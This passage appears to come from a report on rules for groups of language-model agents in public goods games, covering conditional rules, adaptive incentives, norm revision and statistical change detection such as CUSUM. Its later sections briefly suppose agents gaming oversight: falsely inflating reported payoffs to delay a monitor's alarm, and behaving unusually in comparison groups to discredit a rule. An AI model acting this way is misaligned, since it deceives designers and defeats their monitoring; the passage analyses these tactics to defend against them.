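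The wording of a rule can change how agents behave even when the rule stays the same. Chen tested this with GPT-5.1 in 17 settings by deleting the sentence that said the poorest agent would be eliminated, while leaving the rule in force. In games with a single round, the group lost its poorest agent 81 percent of the time with the sentence and 22 percent without it. Deleting the sentence raised average contributions from 29 to 129 percent of the target. A search that varied only the payoffs would have missed this effect.

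Hiding the rule lowered the rate less in three-round games, from 87 to 65 percent. After the first elimination, many agents worked out whom the rule targeted. The agents' goal also affected the rate. The standard instructions told them to survive and become the richest. With a cooperative goal instead and the sentence in place, the rate was 68 percent.

Chen's game is deliberately simple, with no communication and no loss except elimination. Newer models may also behave differently. Chen therefore recommends testing a rule with the agents and conditions it is meant for, and testing it again whenever the model, instructions, resources or rule changes.

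## Rules that depend on observed payoffs or can be amended

Chen recommends retesting a rule after every change, but this takes time, and the group keeps following the old rule until someone notices the change and writes a replacement. A designer can shorten this delay by building a response to change into the rules. The designer can write a rule that specifies the payoff it depends on, use a program that keeps estimating how agents respond to incentives, or include a procedure for amending the rules.

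### Naming the condition

The rule "contribute 10 if m exceeds 1, otherwise nothing" works only if agents know the multiplier m. If nobody announces it, they can calculate it by dividing what the pool pays out by what the group put in. The rule then becomes "contribute if the pool returned more last round than the group paid in". But once m falls below 1 and everyone stops contributing, the pool is empty and the agents can no longer calculate m. They would go on contributing nothing even if m returned to 1.5.

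A small regular contribution solves this. Suppose each agent contributes 10 tokens after a round in which the pool returned more than the group put in, and 1 token otherwise. When m falls from 1.5 to 0.75, each agent loses 2.5 tokens in the first round and 0.25 in each later round, compared with contributing nothing. Under "contribute 10", each agent would lose 2.5 tokens in every round while m stays at 0.75. When m recovers, the agents find out after one round, which leaves each of them with 10.5 tokens instead of 15.

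The wording also has to make clear that the condition refers to the group's return, because an agent that applied it to its own return would contribute only if m were above 6.

### Learning how agents respond

A designer who pays or charges agents may know what they should do but not how much it takes to get them to do it. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, propose a scheme that learns this as it runs. A planner wants an agent to choose a particular action on a numerical scale. The agent has a private cost ℓ(x) for action x and also pays the planner p per unit, so it chooses the x that minimizes

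ℓ(x) + px.

A negative p is a subsidy. At the minimum, the slope of the private cost ℓ equals −p, so each response reveals that slope at one point. The researchers assume that the cost is a polynomial, so the program can estimate the coefficients by least squares, a standard way to fit a curve to noisy data.

One agent in their simulation has the cost x + 0.5x², where x lies between −1 and 1. Without an incentive it chooses −1. The slope at the planner's target of 0.5 is 1.5, so a subsidy of 1.5 per unit brings the agent to the target. The other two agents need 4.25 and 1.75. The planner starts without knowing any of this, and in each round the program does the following for each agent:

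1. It compares the remaining uncertainty in its estimate with a threshold that falls over time.
2. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, the program probes. It sets a random incentive, observes the response and updates the estimate. It ignores responses at either end of the scale, because an agent at its limit would respond in the same way to many different incentives.
3. Otherwise, it sets the incentive that should produce the target action according to the estimate, and leaves the estimate unchanged.

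Since the threshold keeps falling, the program always returns to probing, but less and less often.

Vasileiou and colleagues define regret as the sum over all rounds of the squared distance between the agents' actions and the target, which differs from regret in the minimax criterion. They prove that after t rounds this sum is at most of the order of t^γ × log t, where γ controls how much the program probes and the best permitted value is 2/3. At that value, ignoring the logarithm, running the scheme eight times as long quadruples the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round. Simulations with three agents, repeated 100 times, matched the predicted rates, but average regret hardly fell during the simulated period when the random incentives varied too little.

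The scheme is better suited to unknown payoffs than to changing ones. The proof assumes that each agent's costs stay the same, and the timing of the program's probes depends on how much data it has, regardless of how well its predictions fit. A change in costs would not trigger more probes, and old responses would keep their full weight in the estimate. If the costs changed in round 10,000, the new probes would not outnumber the old ones until roughly round 25,000. A designer could discard the old data when a statistical test signals a change.

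The planner's target is also fixed. In the public goods game, a fall in m from 1.5 to 0.75 moves the best contribution from 10 to 0, but a program that had learned to make agents contribute 10 would keep making them contribute 10. The method also requires agents to respond gradually to incentives, without affecting one another's costs. A selfish agent in the public goods game responds abruptly. At m = 1.5, it keeps everything if the subsidy is below 0.75 per token and contributes everything if the subsidy is higher. The program doesn't use responses at either end of the scale, so it wouldn't use any of this agent's responses.

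### A supervisor that revises the rules

Some changes require a new rule, not just a new price. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) argues that the rules of any system that runs long enough will probably have to be revised because the agents or the system's goals change. In the simplest procedure it describes, human designers rewrite the rules and restart the system.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) outlines how a program could revise norms while the agents keep running. In this framework, a norm consists of a condition under which it applies, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. One component monitors compliance and imposes the sanctions. Another checks whether the system is meeting its objectives and uses the compliance records to decide which norms to replace.

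A replacement norm is a relaxation if it prohibits only some of what the old norm prohibited, and a strengthening if it prohibits all of it and more. Any other replacement is an alteration. In one example, cars on a 10-kilometer road must stay below 15 km/h or pay a fine of €10,000, but the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so it cannot meet this objective. The supervisor can raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply it only to the first half of the road or apply it only in heavy traffic. The first two changes let a car obey the limit and finish within 35 minutes, but the third does not if traffic is heavy the whole way. The supervisor could also cut the fine to €5, but this would meet the objective only by encouraging drivers to break the limit.

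In another example, drivers often ignore a 50 km/h limit, so the neighborhood is too noisy. The supervisor can raise the fine or extend the limit to the surrounding area. Dell'Anna and colleagues illustrate an alteration by reversing which of two cars must wait at a narrow stretch of road.

Compliance records help the supervisor decide whether to revise the rule or its enforcement. Under the evolved rules at m = 0.75, agents complied and the group still became poorer, so the rule was at fault. If agents had contributed little at m = 1.5, the supervisor should have looked at enforcement instead. To distinguish these cases, the supervisor has to observe contributions as well as results, because a payout of 45 tokens could come from contributions of 60 tokens at m = 0.75 or 30 tokens at m = 1.5. The supervisor also needs a suitable measure of welfare, since the stability score did not reflect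 the loss.

Dell'Anna and colleagues assume perfect monitoring and report no experiments. According to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), monitors that detect every violation can be expensive or infeasible. The paper's method reconstructs the actions that the monitors missed. In the public goods game, a supervisor that knows the payout and five of the six contributions can calculate the sixth only if it also knows the multiplier.

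### What voting at m = 0.75 shows

In the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, the agents revised the rules by voting. At m = 0.75, the groups that voted ended up with more tokens than those with the evolved rules. The researchers conclude that the agents' own rules adapt to the incentives, and they recommend deliberation where incentives may shift. But the two sets of rules differ in who wrote them and in which multiplier the writer knew about. The table gives tokens per agent at m = 0.75.

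| | Written for m = 1.5 | Written for m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| By vote | Not tested | 263 |
| By search | 226 | Not tested |

A search at m = 0.75 might well have produced the rule "contribute nothing", which is worth up to 300 tokens. Voting groups contributed about a third of their tokens at both m = 1.5 and m = 0.75, so the rules agents voted for at 1.5 might have done about as well at 0.75 as the rules they wrote at 0.75.

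The groups without rules averaged 251 tokens, so they achieved about two thirds of the voting groups' advantage over the evolved rules without voting, just by not being ordered to contribute everything. The agents under the evolved rules obeyed that order even though they received the same kind of game instructions as the others, including the multiplier.

A fairer comparison would use a conditional rule evolved over several multipliers. The program could run each candidate at 0.75, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, tell the language model the whole range and rank candidates by tokens. The researchers could then test the winner at new values, such as 0.8 and 1.35, against groups that vote at those values. If the evolved rule did at least as well, the earlier advantage of voting probably came from knowing the multiplier. Otherwise, voting itself would seem to help.

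An easier first step would be to write the rule by hand: "Contribute 10 if the multiplier is above 1, otherwise contribute 0, and never punish." Agents who obeyed it would average 450 tokens at a multiplier of 1.5 and 300 at 1.0 and 0.75. No condition in the experiment averaged more at any of these multipliers.

Niranjani and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a hybrid in which a search produces the first rules and the agents amend them as conditions change. If the agents voted every ten rounds, a fall to 0.75 just after a vote would make each agent lose 25 tokens before the group could respond.

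An incomplete amendment could also leave the group worse off than no amendment. Suppose the agents voted to stop contributing but kept the evolved rule that makes each agent spend a token punishing someone who contributed less than 10. Every agent who obeyed the new rule would then be liable to punishment under the old one. Six punishment tokens a round would destroy 24 of the group's 60 tokens, leaving 6 for each agent, compared with 7.5 under the original rules. The agents could easily make this mistake because they vote on each amendment separately. A search would be more likely to avoid it because it tests the whole rule set at once.

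### Whether language-model agents adjust

Amendment by vote depends on agents changing their minds when the payoffs change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where contributing can be wasteful or worthwhile. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left; otherwise, they all lose everything with probability p. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 at p = 0.1 and 4 at p = 0.9. The group should contribute nothing when p is below one half and reach the target when it is above.

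The researchers ran 3,950 games. The table shows how much each agent contributed on average when all six used the same model. The best contribution is 0 at p = 0 and p = 0.1, and 20 at p = 0.9. In the version with a stated goal, the prompt used neutral wording and stated that only an agent's own final cash mattered. The last column shows how often the models answered correctly when asked separately whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target paid more than contributing nothing and missing it.

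| Model | Original prompt, p = 0 / 0.1 / 0.9 | Stated goal, p = 0 / 0.1 / 0.9 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 / 20.6 / 21.2 | 0.3 / 19.8 / 20.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 / 20.0 / 20.0 | 1.4 / 20.2 / 20.0 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 / 20.0 / 19.8 | 0.2 / 7.7 / 20.1 | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 / 18.4 / 18.4 | 4.8 / 6.4 / 10.1 | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 / 31.9 / 38.2 | 36.7 / 36.7 / 38.7 | 46% |

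With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk to avert. Only Grok contributed noticeably more at a risk of 90 percent than at 10 percent, and this difference largely disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. When people played the original version of the game, half the groups met the target at a risk of 90 percent, and none did at 10 percent. With the stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

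The agents answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly, so they had not misread them. Claude, Gemini and GPT also usually identified which strategy paid more. At p = 0.1, in the first and fifth rounds, 97 percent of their answers favored contributing nothing. Yet the agents that gave these answers contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at p = 0.9. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but not the contributions at p = 0. The questions also set out the two outcomes side by side, which the game did not.

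The models responded more to the other players than to risk. Huynh and colleagues placed single agents with five scripted partners who always contributed the same amount. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5 percent, even including its interaction with partner type. For a player who always made the best choice, risk would have explained half of the variation.

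None of these agents had a written conditional rule. The experiment shows that the models seldom supply a condition themselves, but they might still follow one written by a designer. The agents in Niranjani and colleagues' study obeyed a direct order almost perfectly even when it was harmful, so they might also obey "contribute 2 if the risk is above 50 percent, otherwise nothing". Some models also adjust without instructions, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the groups without rules.

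*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) studied how unwritten norms recover from a change in membership. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four, with a multiplier of 1.6. The researchers ran each condition ten times on each of four small models. In some conditions, the agents discussed what to do before contributing. After round 10 or 20, the researchers replaced four agents with newcomers whose idea of the right contribution was half the prevailing one. Five rounds after the later replacement, the newcomers contributed almost as much as the others, but a gap remained after the earlier one. Discussion helped recovery more than any other mechanism they tested.

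The multiplier m did not change, so returning to the old level was the right response. If m had fallen below 1, returning to that level would have been harmful. The discussions suggest that these groups might be slow to respond to such a change. From the first seven rounds to the last six, the share of messages in favor of keeping contributions unchanged rose from 74 to 95 percent, and counterproposals fell from 23 to 5 percent.

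How readily a group revises its norms also depends on the model. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents fished from a shared lake without being told how their actions led to payoffs. Each round, they proposed norms and voted for one. When the fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups kept adjusting how much fishing their norm allowed and often lasted the full 50 rounds. GPT-4o groups barely changed their norm and typically lasted about 30 rounds. When agents could vote but not learn from more successful peers, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models in that test.

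### Misreadings, false reports and captured votes

A precise rule can fail if a single agent behaves differently. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target by contributing almost exactly the required amount. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Claude groups contributed slightly more than necessary and could absorb the shortfall. An agent that misread a condition could cause the same failure, so a designer may want to ask for a little more than the minimum.

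If the rule relies on agents to report the multiplier, a free-rider has a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the multiplier m is 0.75, but the other five agents believe it is 1.5 and contribute 10 tokens each. The free-rider ends the round with 16.25 tokens, and the others end with 6.25 each. If everyone knew the true multiplier and contributed nothing, each would have 10. The multiplier should therefore come from the game itself or from payouts that every agent can check.

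A majority can also use an amendment procedure against the minority. In the procedure of Niranjani and colleagues, a single vote can pass an amendment if everyone else abstains. When five agents remain, three can pass a rule that makes the other two contribute 10 tokens each and exempts themselves. At m = 1.5, the three then have 16 tokens each and the other two have 6, whereas all five would have 15 if everyone contributed. The group's total falls from 75 to 60. The Overseer makes this more tempting because it eliminates the poorest agent. None of the voted rule sets printed in the paper does this, and a designer could prevent it by requiring every rule to apply equally to all agents.

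Agents might also vote to remove a sanction they need. In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, where agents followed simple formulas, cooperation collapsed faster after punishment was switched off in round 15. A group could easily make this mistake, because agents rarely have to use a sanction that works. For example, agents hardly ever used the evolved punishment rule, but that doesn't show whether they needed the threat. Before a repeal takes effect, a designer could test this by simulating the group without the sanction.

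## Detecting a payoff change before a rule does harm

In the public goods game, agents can calculate the multiplier from a single round and adjust their contributions. In many other situations payoffs are noisy, and a bad round could mean the payoffs have changed or just that the group was unlucky. Change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with telling these apart as the data arrive.

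### False alarms, delay and CUSUM

Suppose the group gets one reading of the return per token each round, normally distributed around the true multiplier m with a standard deviation of 1. At some unknown time, m falls from 1.5 to 0.75. If the agents stop contributing after one low reading, they will often stop when m has not changed. If they wait until they are certain, each full contributor loses 2.5 tokens in every round between the fall and the stop. Any method therefore has to balance such false alarms against delay, the number of rounds between a change and the alarm.

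One simple method is to raise an alarm after a single extreme reading. To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 rounds, the group would have to wait for a reading below −1.59, which takes about 104 rounds on average after the change. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which Page published in 1954, is much faster because it adds up weaker evidence:

1. The program starts with a total W of zero.
2. After each reading x, it calculates Z, the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is after the change than before it.
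3. It adds Z to W. If the result is negative, it sets W back to zero.
4. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

As a formula, the total after reading n is

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + Z_n).

In this example, Z = 0.75 × (1.125 − x), where 1.125 is halfway between the two multipliers. A reading x is evidence of a change if it is below 1.125 and evidence against one if it is above.

| Reading x | Z | W |
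|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| 1.4 | −0.21 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.65 |

Because W can't fall below zero, a long run of good rounds doesn't build up credit that later bad rounds would have to cancel.

Z averages −0.281 per round before the change and +0.281 after it. Lorden showed in 1971 that with a threshold of ln γ, false alarms are at least γ rounds apart on average (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*). For the worst possible timing and earlier readings, the delay is then about ln γ divided by the average of Z after the change. No method with the same limit on false alarms can do much better when γ is large, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for worst-case delay. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for worst-case delay measured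 this way.

With one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, the delay is about

ln(1000) / 0.281 = 25 rounds,

which costs a full contributor about 61 tokens. Stricter limits on false alarms add little to this. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 rounds instead of 1,000 would add about eight rounds. Noise matters more, because doubling the standard deviation of the readings would quadruple the delay.

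Lorden's threshold of 6.9 is also higher than it needs to be. By a standard approximation, it would put false alarms in this example about 8,500 rounds apart, not 1,000. Lowering it to 4.8 would put them 1,000 rounds apart and shorten the delay to about 17 rounds. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) warn of a similar problem in software that monitors machine-learning models. They found that some common ways of setting thresholds made false alarms orders of magnitude rarer than the user had asked for, which made the detectors less sensitive than they could have been.

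### When switching beats a compromise

The multiplier may recover later. Suppose it alternates between 1.5 and 0.75. Each period with a constant multiplier is called a regime. While the group contributes nothing, a second CUSUM checks for the rise. If it detects the rise as quickly as the first detects the fall, each agent misses out on 5 tokens a round for about 25 rounds, or about 123 tokens in total. Averaged with the 61 tokens lost after each fall, the loss is 92 tokens per regime.

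The alternative is to always contribute 6.67 tokens, which has a regret of 1.67 tokens per round. Switching is better once regimes last more than about 55 rounds.

| Average regret per agent per round | 25-round regimes | 50-round regimes | 100-round regimes | 500-round regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch after an alarm | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Always contribute 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
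| Always contribute 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When regimes last only 25 rounds, the group reacts just as the payoffs change back, so its contribution is wrong nearly all the time.

As the last row shows, the fixed contribution of 6.67 minimizes the largest regret, not the average. If both regimes are equally common, always contributing 10 is a better fixed rule, and switching beats it only when regimes last more than about 74 rounds. Compared with the fixed 6.67, switching breaks even at about 39 rounds with the faster threshold of 4.8, down from 55, even after counting losses from false alarms.

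These delays are long compared with the experiments on evolved rules. The public goods games of Niranjani and colleagues lasted 40 rounds. If their payoffs had been this noisy and m had fallen halfway through, the 25-round delay would have run past the end of the game.

### Small contributions as a test

The second CUSUM needs readings, so the group has to keep making small test contributions while m is low. If every agent contributes one token, each loses 0.25 tokens a round. If a reading from 6 tokens is as precise as one from 60, the break-even point stays close to 55 rounds.

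With fewer tokens in the pool, though, the readings may be noisier. If the return on each token varies independently, a pool of 6 tokens gives readings with ten times the variance of a pool of 60. The second CUSUM would then take about 246 rounds to detect a recovery, and each agent would miss out on about 1,100 tokens. Larger tests detect a recovery sooner but waste more tokens while m is low. If the low regime lasts 1,000 rounds, the best test size is slightly more than 2 tokens per agent.

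When a test with a single token is precise enough, one agent can do it for everyone, and the group loses 0.25 tokens a round instead of 1.5. But the tester falls one token behind the others every round. This is dangerous in a game where an Overseer eliminates the poorest player, so the agents should take turns testing.

### A harmful change or just a change

Full contribution is still best when the multiplier m falls to 1.2, but a CUSUM designed to detect a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 will often raise an alarm for this smaller fall too. The designer can instead test for a fall from 1 to 0.75, because contributing stops being useful at m = 1. The table compares the two tests, each with a threshold that gives one false alarm per 1,000 rounds at its starting value (1.5 or 1).

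| Multiplier | Gain per round from contributing 10 instead of 0 | Rounds to alarm, 1.5 against 0.75 | Rounds to alarm, 1 against 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 1,000 | over a million |
| 1.2 | 2 | 86 | 52,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 50 | 6,100 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 33 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | −0.5 | 28 | 480 |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | 17 | 83 |

The second test almost never triggers on a harmless fall, but it takes five times as long to detect a drop to 0.75. By then a full contributor has lost about 208 tokens, compared with 41 under the first test. Which test is better depends on how common harmless changes are.

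Both tests assume a particular multiplier after the change, but a designer rarely knows what it will be. Tze Leung Lai, whose work Tartakovsky and colleagues review, dealt with this in 1998 by averaging the likelihood over many possible multipliers. His method also uses only a limited number of recent readings, which keeps the computation manageable when readings depend on one another.

Some changes are predictable and need no alarm. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a program that classifies pictures of animals. Its night-time images always differ from the full range of images it was trained on, so a detector that responded to any difference would raise an alarm every night. They argue that users should be able to declare such changes in advance. If the multiplier always fell at night, the detector could compare each night with earlier nights.

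### Monitoring the errors of a deployed model

Research on monitoring machine-learning models has made the same distinction between harmful and harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor a model's risk, meaning its average loss on a scale with fixed limits, such as its error rate. Their method, which first appeared in 2021, has three steps:

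1. Before the model goes into use, the program tests it on labelled examples and calculates an upper limit for its normal risk.
2. After each new case, the program compares the model's answer with the correct one and updates a lower limit for the average risk since the start.
3. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance that the user has chosen.

If the average risk never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the user also chooses. CUSUM, by contrast, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Ordinary confidence limits would not provide this guarantee, because they are right, say, 90 percent of the time at any one check, and a program that checks after every case has many chances to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that hold at all times simultaneously. Their method assumes that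 cases are independent and that correct answers become available, possibly after a delay, but it allows the data to keep changing in any way.

In one experiment, researchers tested a model on distorted images of handwritten digits. Only shifting the digits consistently did serious harm to the model's accuracy, even though it looks to a person like the mildest distortion. A designer may find it just as hard to guess which payoff changes will make a rule harmful.

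An average taken since the start responds slowly to a change in payoffs. If agents gain 5 tokens a round from contributing for 100 rounds and then lose 2.5 a round, their average gain stays positive for almost another 200 rounds. One solution is to start a new test every round and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has at most a δ chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds.

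Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, track the current risk instead of the average since the start. Their program makes imaginary bets that the risk is above a limit ε. It starts with a wealth of 1, and after each loss z between 0 and 1 it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ is the size of the bet. The program may base λ only on earlier data. If the risk stays at or below ε, no way of betting can be expected to make money, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the program therefore raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 10. This works for any kind of change and does not require independent cases, but the program needs to learn the loss after every decision.

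Bets lost during a long period without a change can delay the alarm. Suppose a program bets a fixed amount each round on whether contributing nothing would have been better than contributing 10. Each round at m = 0.75 increases its wealth by 25 percent, and each round at m = 1.5 halves it. If m is 0.75 from the start, the alarm comes after 11 rounds. If m is 1.5 for ten rounds first, the alarm comes 42 rounds after the drop to 0.75. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting to zero. Timans and colleagues reduce it by betting less, or nothing, when recent losses are low. In data on the wear of ship turbines, basing the bets on the last 50 steps instead of the whole history cut the average delay from 1,416 steps to 394.

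The table shows their average delays with the 50-step window and a false-alarm limit of 10 percent.

| Task | Change | One case per step | 50 cases per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting unfamiliar images | Sudden | 90 | 22 |
| Spotting unfamiliar images | In steps | 349 | 131 |
| Classifying satellite images | Over five years | 239 | 45 |
| Predicting turbine wear | Gradual | 394 | 284 |

Most of the first figure is probably a 100-step start-up period in which the program only collected data. A plain average of the last 50 losses detected the stepwise change after 77 steps, but it exceeded the false-alarm limit for 71 percent of the settings the researchers monitored. Watching many cases at once shortens the wait but uses more data. For the satellite images, 45 steps of 50 cases each used 2,250 cases in total. A designer who runs many groups of agents under the same rules could shorten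 the wait in the same way, as long as the payoffs change for all the groups together.

### When correct answers are scarce

Checking every case is often impractical. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that at each step the program learns the correct answer for one case and has 15 others without answers. A second model supplies answers for all 16, some of which may be wrong. The program uses these answers to calculate the average loss on the 15 cases, then corrects that average using the second model's estimated error on the case with a known answer. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, so a poor one delays the alarm but doesn't weaken the limit on false alarms.

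The improvement in speed was modest. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average risk passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses only the known answers. When a language model faced harder questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

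Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, present a method that doesn't need correct answers once the model is in use. They train a second model to predict when the first will make a large error, then monitor how often it predicts one. Their second models were poor at predicting the exact size of errors but still identified many of the large ones. The limit on false alarms holds only if the second model's wrong warnings don't become more common after the data change, which nobody can check without correct answers. Another method that used no correct answers raised no alarm in the noisy-image test by Zhang and colleagues.

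### What to monitor when the system is a rule

For a rule, the equivalent of a correct answer is how well the group would have done under a better rule, which nobody observes directly. The group's own score can be a poor substitute. In the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, the score of the evolved rules rose slightly as m fell, because the benchmark it was measured against shrank, so an alarm for a falling score would not have gone off.

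Counting tokens would have revealed the loss in that experiment, but it can mislead elsewhere. When m falls from 1.5 to 1.2, full contributors go from 15 tokens a round to 12, even though no other contribution would earn them more. When m rises from 0.75 to 1.5, agents who contribute nothing still have 10 tokens a round, but their regret rises from 0 to 5. The designer should therefore monitor regret, or at least the difference in payoff between the current rule and one good alternative.

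The most direct way to detect a payoff change is to keep a comparison group that plays the same game without the rules. The published scores suggest that this would have worked well. At m = 1.5, the groups with evolved rules beat those without rules on all ten seeds, by at least 0.037. At m = 0.75, they fell behind on nine seeds and led by 0.009 on the tenth. An alarm set to go off at any lead below 0.02 would have been right in all 20 comparisons, although such a threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. The shrinking scoring scale doesn't undermine the comparison because both groups are scored on it. However, each comparison uses the final scores of a 40-round game, so the warning would come only in time for the next game.

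A comparison group without rules also earns less while the rules still work. At m = 1.5, agents without rules each ended up with about 160 fewer tokens than agents with rules. If one group in ten served as the comparison, the average loss across all agents would be about 16 tokens per agent per game.

A trial has to change the behavior of the whole group. Releasing a single agent from the rule would lose far fewer tokens, but the monitor would wrongly classify a working rule as harmful, because a lone free-rider earns more than it would by contributing, even at m = 1.5. For example, all six agents could contribute nothing in one round out of 50. At m = 1.5, this would reduce each agent's earnings by an average of 0.1 tokens a round, but the trial might also change how the agents behave afterwards.

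In a simple game, the designer can calculate what the alternative would earn. In a more complex one, a simulation with the current payoffs could estimate this if the simulated agents respond as the real ones do. The correction that Zhang and colleagues used would suit this problem, because simulations would provide many comparisons with little effort and a few real comparison groups would show how far off the simulations were. Nobody seems to have published a study that tries this with rules for groups of agents.

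### Gradual changes and manipulated readings

The payoffs may also change slowly. Suppose m falls steadily from 1.5 to 0.75 over 100 rounds. Contributing becomes harmful at about round 67. W tends to rise from round 50, when m falls below 1.125, and without noise it would reach the threshold of 6.9 at about round 100. A full contributor would have lost about 41 tokens by then, less than the 61 lost after a sudden fall, because the harm builds up slowly.

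Slow changes are more dangerous if the program keeps updating its baseline. If it compared each reading with the average of the last 50, the multiplier would never be more than about 0.19 below that average during the decline, so a monitor set to detect a drop of 0.75 would probably miss the decline. The designer can avoid this by comparing readings with a fixed value, such as 1, the multiplier below which contributing does harm.

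Free-riders may also exaggerate the multiplier to keep the others contributing. Suppose all six agents see the same reading and the program averages their reports. One agent can stop W from rising on average by adding 2.25 to every reading it reports. With the threshold of 6.9, this would delay the alarm from about 25 rounds to more than 100. If the program used the median report instead, a single false report would make no difference. But in the public goods experiment by Kumar and colleagues, three of the six agents were free-riders. If three agents reported the same false reading, the median would lie halfway between the true and false values. This is another reason to take readings from the game's own records.

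Agents can also manipulate comparison groups. Those that dislike a rule could cooperate unusually well whenever they play without it, to make the rule look unnecessary. The designer can make this harder by not telling agents which games are comparisons.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm doesn't prove that the payoffs have changed. If m falls from 1.5 to 0.75 once every 200 rounds and false alarms occur once every 1,000, about five alarms in six are real. The average multiplier after an alarm is then 0.875, which is below 1, so the group should stop contributing. If m falls only once every 2,000 rounds, two alarms in three are false. The average multiplier is then 1.25, and the group does better on average if it keeps contributing while it collects more evidence. Stopping is better on average once the probability that m has fallen exceeds two thirds.

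A designer who doesn't know how often payoffs change could use the minimax-regret contribution as a temporary fallback. The table shows the largest loss per agent if the group uses each fallback for 25 rounds.

| Fallback | If the alarm was false (m = 1.5) | If the alarm was real (m = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute 10 | 0 | 63 |
| Contribute 6.67 | 42 | 42 |
| Contribute 0 | 125 | 0 |

Contributing 6.67 also lets the group keep getting readings. If these are as precise as before, the average of 25 new ones has a standard error of 0.2. The group can then decide by whether this average is above or below 1.125, and it will be right about 97 percent of the time. If a large loss would be irreversible, the group should instead contribute less, or nothing.

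When several different changes are possible, the program must also identify which one has happened. A fall in the multiplier calls for lower contributions, but a rise in the cost of punishment might call for a different sanction. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe procedures that both detect a change and identify it. These procedures compare each possible change with the others and with no change, and limit the probability of naming the wrong one.

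The designer should write and test the fallback before the rule goes into use, because a search that takes hours per simulation can't produce one during a 25-round delay. The fallback also has to replace every part of the rule set that depends on the old payoffs, including any instruction to punish agents who contribute less than 10.

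## What robustness costs in peak performance

A group that cuts its contributions after a false alarm loses tokens it could have kept. A designer who instead picks one rule that is tolerable in every game accepts a loss like this all the time. It is easiest to measure in the game the designer expects. If g₀ is that game, r₀ is the best rule for it and r is the robust rule, then

cost of robustness = W(r₀, g₀) − W(r, g₀).

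A designer can get higher welfare in the worst game by accepting lower welfare in the expected one. The rules that give the highest possible welfare in the worst game for each level of welfare in the expected game form a frontier. If the designer expects a multiplier of m = 1.5 and fears 0.75, the fixed contributions from 0 to 10 tokens form a straight frontier, and each extra token of welfare in the worst game lowers welfare in the expected game by two tokens.

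If a rule is inside the frontier, another rule can have both a better peak and a better worst case. The voting groups of Niranjani and colleagues are an example. Agents in these groups each earned 106 fewer tokens than agents under the evolved rules at m = 1.5, and 37 more at m = 0.75. If every agent had contributed 2.5 tokens a round and never punished anyone, each would have earned as much as the voters at m = 1.5, and 55 tokens more than under the evolved rules at m = 0.75.

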